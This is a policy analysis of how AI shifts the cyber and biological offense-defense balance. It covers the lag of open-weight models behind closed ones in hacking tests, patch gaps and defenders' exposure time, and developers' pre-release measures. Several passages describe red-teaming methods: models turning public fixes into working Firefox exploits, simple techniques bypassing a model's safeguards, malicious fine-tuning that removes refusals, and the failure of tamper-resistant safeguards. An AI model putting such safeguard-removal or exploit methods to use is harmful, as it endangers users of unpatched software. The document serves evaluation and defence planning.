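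For this reason, it may not make sense to speak of a single balance for all of cybersecurity. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that people use the term for different things, including the cost of attacking, the damage done and the difficulty. An expensive attack, for example, can still be ruinous. The paper argues that looking for ways to shift the balance towards defence is more useful than deciding which side it favours. That is good advice for a software company, which has to improve its defences anyway, but governments still need to judge the balance when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

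### Software, where the repair has to arrive in time

AI has become very good at the defender's first task, finding flaws. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, competing systems found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in software and patched 61%. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and no attackers were trying to exploit them first. Still, the contest showed that AI systems could both find and patch many flaws.

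The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, repaired 271 flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found in a single evaluation. The flaws were of familiar kinds, but finding so many was new. Mozilla predicted an end to unknown flaws, which is what Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies for a defender that searches thoroughly enough. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that AI-written bug reports had until recently been mostly useless and wasted programmers' time. Within a few months the models improved, and so did Mozilla's methods of directing them and filtering out their mistakes.

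But users remain exposed until a repair is installed on their computers. Firefox is an open-source program, so anyone can read its code, and repairs often appear there before Mozilla ships them in a new version. During this delay, known as the patch gap, attackers can use the public repair as a clue to a flaw that still exists on users' computers. Organisations often add a second delay. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), they may need to test an update in case it crashes their systems, and many updates require them to take a system out of service.

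The patch gap is an old weakness, but exploiting it used to take scarce expertise. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether it still does. With colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, they gave the task to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model had only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Visiting a malicious web page would have been enough to give the attacker access to a user's files and saved passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing to produce, and the fastest took 12 hours.

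Although the price is low, the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal would have to pay for some of this preparation, though only once. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing, so a well-defended program can still resist attack. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models, and they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

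Their result still undermines the hope that this ability would stay with responsible developers. Epoch's researchers described the task as a security exercise and met no refusals. In tests at Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple methods to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They acknowledge that defenders can also benefit from the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places it only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

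The problem also affects software whose source code is secret, such as Windows. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced eight working attacks from 18 Firefox patches and another eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows. SecurityWeek reports that the model completed all eight Windows attacks within 18 hours, whereas a Windows update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the computers in a managed fleet. Turning such an attack into a real campaign would take further work, but an attacker would have most of a week to do it.

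Each flaw that defenders find and repair is one fewer for later attackers, but publishing the repair may help attackers until it reaches users. If AI multiplies the number of repairs and delivery stays as slow as before, software could therefore become more dangerous for a while before it becomes safer. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which is faster than most of the software industry, but Epoch's model needed less than two days.

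### Biology, where no one can send out an update

A defender against disease faces a much longer delay. Scientists have to identify a new pathogen, develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and deliver it to people one at a time, while the disease spreads without any further effort by the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites one study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours offence and that AI may tilt the balance further that way. A single study cannot settle the question, but the slowness of medical defences makes its conclusion plausible.

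The strongest reason for doubt is that a biological attack takes more than knowledge. LeCun argued in the podcast that having instructions is very different from building a weapon. Even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would blow up a dozen engines before one worked, and laboratory work is hard for similar reasons. LeCun also pointed out that a biological weapon could spread back to the people who released it. That risk has made such weapons unattractive to states, though it would not deter a doomsday cult.

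LeCun told TIME that a RAND study had found that models of that time gave no help with planning a biological attack beyond what was available online, but he conceded that future systems were "a different story". Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies had released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These tests do not show that a novice has succeeded with a model's help, but the potential harm is so large that the companies were right not to wait for such evidence.

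By Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning, defenders are also at a disadvantage in biology, at least if each new disease needs its own remedy, because every possible pathogen is then a separate gap to close. Measures that work against many diseases at once, such as early detection and cleaner indoor air, are more promising because they could in principle close most of these gaps together. But they require a lot of construction and equipment, which AI can speed up much less than it can speed up software.

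### Fraud and persuasion

LeCun's optimism is most convincing for fraud and propaganda. In the podcast, he imagined a hostile government using AI to talk to every American voter. He argued that its messages would never reach them, because each voter's personal AI assistant would be at least as capable as the government's and would treat the messages as spam. Email filters already work roughly like this, and they do not have to be perfect, because one message that gets through rarely causes a catastrophe.

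The plan depends on everyone having a good assistant and letting it screen everything. The people most exposed to fraud may be the last to get one, and an assistant that controls what its owner sees would itself be a valuable target. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI in scams and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or serious it is. They also report that in experiments, content written by AI can be as effective as content written by people. If it is only as effective, AI makes propaganda much cheaper to produce but no more persuasive, so better filters have a reasonable chance of keeping up.

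### Signs that the balance is shifting

For software, the most useful measure compares how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it is published with how long defenders take to install the fix. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another program, Marimo, in less than ten hours. An organisation that takes a week to install updates is too slow for such cases, whatever AI it uses. If defenders' repair times fall faster than attackers' preparation times, the balance is shifting towards defence.

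The price of a successful attack is another sign. A $1,000 price for breaking into Firefox matters less than whether it rises after Mozilla strengthens the browser, and whether a later open-weight model can break into Chrome for a similar amount. When attacks become cheap, defenders may need to spend their money differently. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a defender who chooses how much to invest in finding flaws and in responding to break-ins, knowing that an attacker will react. When attacks were cheapest, the best plan put all the extra investment into faster response. Compared with investing only in finding flaws, this reduced the expected time under attack from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's own units. The settings were invented, but the reasoning is sensible, since a defender who cannot prevent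 every break-in can still shorten those that occur.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) proposes a more formal sign, the ratio of what an extra unit of AI does for the attacker to what it does for the defender. Above 1, the attacker gains more. When both sides use AI, the ratio has two parts. One reflects how much the attacker's AI strengthens the attack itself, and the other how much it weakens the defender's AI. The second part grows as the defender relies more on AI, so a company that replaces its other protections with an AI monitor may make itself a better target. Nobody can measure this ratio directly, and it describes only the effect of a small change from the present position. It is most useful as a reminder to test defensive AI against attackers who also have AI.

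Counts of newly discovered flaws are easy to obtain, but a rise could mean either that attackers are gaining or that defenders are clearing a backlog. In October 2026, so many critical flaws came to light that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, suggests that the strain on emergency teams looked like "the system working", because more people were trying to repair the internet. He expects the number of flaws to take a long time to level off.

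Overlap between searches is more informative. Suppose two teams independently examine the same program and find 100 flaws each. If 80 are the same, the program probably has about 125 flaws (100 × 100 / 80), and the defenders are close to finding them all. If only five are the same, the estimate is 2,000, and an attacker will easily find something new. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Two teams that use the same AI model will tend to find the same easy flaws, so the true total is likely to be higher than the estimate. But if the overlap between teams using different models rises year after year, defenders have good reason to think they are approaching the safe end of the scale.

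None of these signs works for engineered pandemics, because defenders can't wait for enough attacks to calculate a trend. They have to watch the steps that come before an attack. It would be a bad sign if novices with AI began to complete laboratory tasks that used to require training, and a good sign if the time from identifying a new pathogen to vaccinating most of the population fell from many months to a few weeks.

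## Measuring how long defenders stay ahead

Defenders who work more slowly than attackers can still be safe if they start earlier. The strongest hacking abilities have so far appeared first in closed models, which gives defenders some months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). How much it protects people depends on how long it lasts and how much defenders can get done in that time.

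### Why any lead runs out

Toner's argument rests on two trends in cost. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but once a model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls steeply, because chips improve and developers learn to get the same result with less computing. If reproducing some ability costs $300 million at first and the price falls by two thirds a year, it will cost $100 million after one year, about $11 million after three and little more than $1 million after five. Most people never have to pay even that much, because once one developer reaches that level and publishes the weights, everyone else pays only to run the model.

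The hardware needed to run it shrinks too. Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found a shorter interval, with models small enough for consumer hardware matching the frontier within a year.

For this reason Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target covers whichever models are the most advanced at the time. A government that wants to limit who can train them can watch the largest computing clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and are hard to hide. A fixed-capability target covers one ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, that a policy tries to keep away from people who would misuse it. That ability takes fewer resources to develop every year, so the authorities have to watch more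 and more people to achieve the same result. Export controls on chips may hold back a rival's largest cluster, but they cannot stop someone from setting up eight chips in a basement.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up checking anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Crime and terrorism require only a fixed level of AI capability, so Toner expects permanent efforts to keep dangerous models from spreading to be both invasive and ineffective. A shorter delay is still worthwhile if defenders use the time.

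Some people reply that the frontier is what matters, because defenders with the best models can beat attackers with older ones. Toner is right to accept this only in part, since much of defence consists of installing updates and manufacturing vaccines. Toner also concedes that the whole approach could fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

The buffer can begin before any model has the ability, as soon as people can clearly see it coming. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. A good forecast therefore lengthens the buffer without delaying any model's release.

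### The lag in hacking ability

Researchers usually measure the lead by testing a new open-weight model, finding the older closed model that performs about as well, and counting the months between their releases. This method cannot measure how long today's best closed models will stay ahead, because that depends on open-weight models that nobody has released yet.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a detailed comparison of this kind in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each model made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws and cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for an expert with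 more than ten years' security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs, and could read and write up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when new. AISI estimated the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight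 models it had tested in 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, was stronger than GLM-5.2 but well behind the frontier. AISI tested it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. However, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs.

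The two institutes also gave K3 a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models earned partial credit for getting closer to a working exploit. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. The hardest stage was full control of the target, meaning the ability to run any program on it. K3 achieved this with none of the flaws, while the leading US models achieved it with 20 on average. The US models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

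By October, Z.ai had a better model, GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared it with closed models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many security tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

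In December AISI tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. On the easiest network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 only came close. Neither broke into the hardest network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already done so.

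| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks, July 2026 | V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

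AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, but danger can grow even when the lag stays the same. The best open-weight model in December could do much more than the best one in July, so a hospital that had changed nothing in between was less safe.

### Why the figures differ

The estimates differ partly because the organisations stop counting at different points. Epoch's six to seven months run from the spring to October, when it published the estimate. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so counting from one release to the other, as AISI does, gives only about four to five months. AISI's method is the better guide to how much warning defenders had, because attackers could download the model before October. For K3.1 Pro, the count should arguably run to November, when Moonshot published the weights, rather than October, when the model was available only through a service.

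The choice of threshold can matter just as much. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The open-weight Kimi K3 completed it once in July. Open-weight models were therefore about three months behind if one complete attack is enough to count. But if a model has to succeed in more than half its runs, K3 had not caught up with the two best closed models, which succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten. Ten runs is also a very small sample. A model that succeeds a fifth of the time on average has an 11% chance of failing all ten.

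Easy tests make the lag look shorter than it is. In May, GPT-5.5 seemed nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and Axios wrote that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. Epoch AI later explained that both models had scored near the maximum on many of the tests, and that some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. On harder tests, the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so even if it had matched Mythos Preview, defenders would still have been ahead of people who rely on downloaded models.

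The lag also varies by subject. For general ability, Epoch AI put the average at four months in May 2026, up from about three the previous October. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI warns that its hacking results support no conclusions about other abilities, so a health agency should not use them to plan for engineered diseases.

### What the tests leave out

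The Last Ones was built with a route to the end. Nobody defends the network, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. According to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, the newer networks include basic protections such as real-time antivirus software, but they still have no active defenders.

Alarms matter a great deal when an attacker needs several attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten, as K3 did, has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and will eventually get in if it can keep trying without penalty. If each failure carries a 30% risk that someone notices and permanently shuts the attacker out, the chance of ever getting in drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 27%. That would still be enough for an attacker with thousands of possible targets. The 30% figure is invented, but the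 calculation illustrates how testing on an undefended network can make a moderately capable model look more dangerous than it would be to a company with a competent security team.

The tests can also understate the danger. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, as a determined criminal might. When a model stalled halfway through the network, AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. Better software around the model might fix the second problem. Refusals were hardly an obstacle, and AISI did not have to modify K3.1 Pro to get it to attempt every task.

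The lag in months also leaves out the computing an attacker needs. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per weight, many times more than a gaming card holds. An attacker can rent the hardware, and Martin reports that each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42 to run. A criminal can easily afford that, but the rental provider might notice something or keep records. Someone who wants complete privacy has to buy expensive equipment or wait for a smaller model. Defenders therefore have less time against a well-funded gang than against a lone attacker with a home computer, for whom Epoch's estimate of up to a year is more relevant.

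### How long systems stand exposed

Suppose that a new hacking ability appears in a closed model and reaches an open-weight model 6.5 months later. The organisations at risk start work at once but need nine months to repair their systems, so they stand exposed for 2.5 months. More generally,

exposure = delay + repair time − lead

where the delay is how long defenders wait before they start. If the answer is negative, they finish with time to spare. With the same nine months of repairs, AISI's range of 4 to 7 months leaves them exposed for between two and five months.

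Adding a month to the lead narrows the gap as much as cutting a month from the repairs. Closing it completely would take a 38% longer lead or a 28% shorter repair time. Defenders could also close it by starting 2.5 months before the ability appears, if they had a forecast they trusted. These options look less alike if the lead turns out to be much shorter than expected.

| Preparation | Exposure with the expected lead | Exposure if the lead falls to one month |
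|---|---|---|
| None beyond the nine months of repairs | 2.5 months | 8 months |
| Extending the expected lead to 9 months | 0 | 8 months |
| Cutting repairs to 6.5 months | 0 | 5.5 months |

Faster repairs help even when defenders' lead shrinks, because defenders control their own repairs, while the lead depends on companies that may be competing and governments that may not agree. Faster repairs also help against criminals who already use closed models through stolen accounts, since defenders have no lead over them.

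Repairs also have to be fast because jumps in ability may keep coming. If a comparable jump came every six months, an organisation that needed nine months for each round of repairs would have to start the next round before finishing the last. A longer lead would delay the problem, but an organisation that could handle only one round at a time would still fall further behind with each jump.

Lengthening the lead has the clear advantage of protecting everybody, including organisations that do very little for themselves. Organisations do not all finish their repairs on the same day. If they finish at an even rate over the nine months, 28% are still vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives, and the average exposure across all of them is only about ten days. An extra month of lead, or repairs that took everyone a month less, would cut that average to about four days. But the last to finish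 are exposed for the full 2.5 months, and they are likely to be the small hospitals and local authorities that are least able to cope with a break-in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the observation that a hospital, unlike a ransomware crew, cannot change its tactics in a week.

The months after Mythos Preview were a real test of this kind. Anthropic at first gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, as Fasano and colleagues report. GLM-5.3 followed about four months later. Defenders had used the time, but the number of flaws found does not measure how many repairs had reached users by then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the most capable closed models of December 2026 at some point in 2027, which gives defenders a rough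 date for the next such test.

### What could make the lead collapse

Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would immediately erase the defenders' lead over them. A government would probably keep such a theft secret, so AISI and Epoch would still measure the same lag in published models, and defenders would keep planning as if they had months to prepare. If the thief published the weights, the defenders would also lose their lead over everyone else with enough hardware to run the model.

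Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is slower but does not require a break-in. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Fable, one of Anthropic's models. The site suggests this might explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking, if most of those answers concerned general knowledge and programming. If so, a closed model that refuses to help with hacking would also give imitators few examples of hacking to learn from. The evidence is circumstantial, and any such protection was brief. Three months after K3, Moonshot released a model that matched the best closed models of June.

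Toner worried that a technique would suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and something close to this happened in August 2026. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai attributing every improvement to post-training. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the new model was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The improvement took about two months and did not require new pre-training, the most expensive stage.

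Z.ai has skills and computing power that most outsiders lack, and it knew its own model well, but other people can apply a better training method to the copies they already have. A test on release day therefore gives only a lower bound on what an open-weight model may eventually do. To notice this kind of collapse in time, testers would have to keep applying the newest methods to old models before an attacker does.

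## What developers can do before and after release

Developers are in the best position to run such tests, because they can retrain a model before any attacker has it. If the results are alarming, they can change the model or keep its weights private, which they can't do once they have published the weights.

### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Companies that published a model's weights used to estimate its danger by reporting how often it refused harmful requests. That rate describes the model only as released, and attackers can change the model afterwards. To account for this, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained private copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before the company released it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

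They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained one copy on expert biology questions while it used a web browser, and another on 264 practice puzzles from hacking contests.

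OpenAI judged the results against its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On a test of long written answers about such threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained copy scored higher than experts, who got about 20%. It was worse than experts at spotting errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had made training data for that skill. It beat o3 on only one of the in-house biology tests, by one point, and OpenAI had rated o3, a closed model, below High.

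Retraining barely improved the copy trained for hacking. No model, including o3, could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The copy failed mostly because of general problems such as poor time management or giving up too soon, which more security training did not fix. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model stayed below the High capability threshold in both fields.

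The jump from zero to above expert level is the best argument for this kind of test, since refusals had completely hidden the ability. The hacking result, however, is out of date. A year later an open-weight model was producing working attacks on Firefox, so a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. The review covered only suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days, and it left out the possibility of a biology company heavily retraining the model for its own purposes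 and then publishing the result.

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers already had, because another open-weight model scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues themselves point out the weakness of this reasoning, which is that many small steps can add up to a dangerous one. If each new release raises the best available score by three points, ten releases raise it by 30, even though no single release looks reckless.

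In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, call the approach a moving target and complain that OpenAI decided without outside oversight. The complaint about oversight is slightly unfair given METR's review, although METR could only advise. Their more serious point is that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

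As of November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends tests under hostile retraining as a necessary step before any open-weight release, because ordinary tests can only give a lower bound on what a modified model might do. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, rates Beam's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risks as limited, and outside evaluators supported this where they were involved. But in the report's biology tests, the model answered each knowledge question once, without tools, whereas an attacker would provide tools and keep trying.

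A worst-case test has failed if outsiders later retrain the published model and make it more capable than the developer predicted. Z.ai nearly demonstrated this on its own model when, in about two months, it more than doubled GLM-5.2's skill at developing exploits. Outsiders can catch such a failure only if the developer has published a prediction and a threshold, which is why METR's unanswered request matters.

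### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

If the test shows that retraining would make a model dangerous, the developer can try to make retraining harder. Refusals are easy to remove because they only stop the model from using knowledge it already has. If a model never acquired dangerous knowledge, removing its refusals will not expose any.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier protections, added after pre-training, usually failed within a few dozen steps.

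This is a large improvement, but it might not stop the attacker whom OpenAI imagined. Collecting 300 million tokens of specialised text takes effort, but training such a small model on them takes little computing. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, or about 1.2 × 10^19 in total, which a single data-centre chip can do in less than a day. An attacker with a million dollars could pay for far more computing. It is also uncertain whether the result holds for models hundreds of times larger, which may be better at working out what the filter removed.

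O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limitation, because most of the improvement in OpenAI's retrained biology model came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. Filtering should therefore work best for knowledge that is hard to look up, but that knowledge is also the least likely to be in the training data.

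OpenAI had tried a milder measure with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous material and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model that reads a fact 50 times instead of 100 will probably still learn it, so a developer who wants to keep a model ignorant of a subject has to remove nearly everything about it.

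### Training a model to resist change

Another approach is to keep the knowledge in the model but make the safeguards hard to remove. The developer simulates attacks during training, repeatedly fine-tuning a copy of the model to cause harm and then adjusting the original so that the same attack works less well. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that these safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that modest changes to an attack could defeat such protections, and that tests could easily overstate their durability.

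The developer has to prepare for every kind of change, while the attacker needs only one that works. Besides fine-tuning, an attacker can edit the weights directly, merge the model with another, or train a new model on the original's answers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range of methods.

Resistance to retraining also makes a model less useful to honest users, who often choose an open-weight model because they can adapt it. Fortune (2026) reports that the programming company Cursor used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to help build its own coding agent. A model that resisted all retraining would be useless for this. One that resisted only harmful retraining would be much better, but security training looks much the same whether the user plans to protect systems or break into them.

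Developers can expect people to make copies of almost any popular open-weight model with the refusals removed. Hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss appeared. These copies show that the refusals failed, but not whether filtering the training data worked. To judge the filtering, testers have to find out whether the copies have regained the missing ability, and how much it cost to restore. A protection that raises this cost from $100 to $100,000 would stop many criminals, though it would hardly hinder a government.

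### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to make its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less able to exploit software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed its model getting steadily better at this during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained without these cuts.

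The comparison used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
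|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new model gained 47.7 percentage points on K3 with the cuts and would have gained 57.2 without them, so about five sixths of the improvement seems to have come from training that Moonshot kept. This supports what Zhuo, Ding and colleagues had argued in February 2026 in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, that filtering does little against hacking because the skill comes from a general ability to reason about code, not from memorised attacks. Biology depends more on particular facts, which may be why filtering worked better in *Deep Ignorance*.

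The timing of the filter probably mattered too. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training their models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, so it presumably retained whatever K3 had already learned about security.

An attacker could recover part of the capability Moonshot removed by making a few more attempts, or could download DeepSeek's model instead. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a score of 81% in three attempts would mean a 42.5% chance of success per attempt. Five attempts would then bring the released model to about 94%, which is higher than the unfiltered version's score in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this.

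Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, not that it was harmless. The British test results described earlier broadly support this, since K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June but not the strongest ones available. But K3.1 Pro lacks the monitoring that comes with closed models and can stop an attacker. A rule that lets open-weight models follow closed ones at a fixed distance also sets no limit on how dangerous those models may become.

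Still, it was useful for Moonshot to publish the comparison, and Maier suggests asking other developers to do the same. The obvious next step is to retrain the released model on the material that Moonshot removed and report how much it costs to get back to 90.5%. If it costs only a few thousand dollars, the filter protects people only from attackers who don't try to retrain the model.

### What open weights are good for

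If a developer cannot make the weights safe to publish, it can keep them private and sell access through a monitored service, but people then lose the considerable benefits of open weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, wrote in 2024 that open weights bring poorer organisations into AI research and reduce the dominance of a few large companies. They also let people use a model without sharing their data, so a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company can run the model in its own building. The developer cannot later cut off the hospital's access or raise the price.

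Safety research also depends on open weights, because researchers outside the big companies could hardly have studied stripped models or emergent misalignment without models they could alter. Moonshot adds that open-weight models help defenders check old software that nobody else looks at. This is plausible because the owners of such software are often too small to get early access to the best closed models.

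The economic value of open-weight models is hard to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but acknowledges that few studies cover open-weight models themselves. It also counts more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face.

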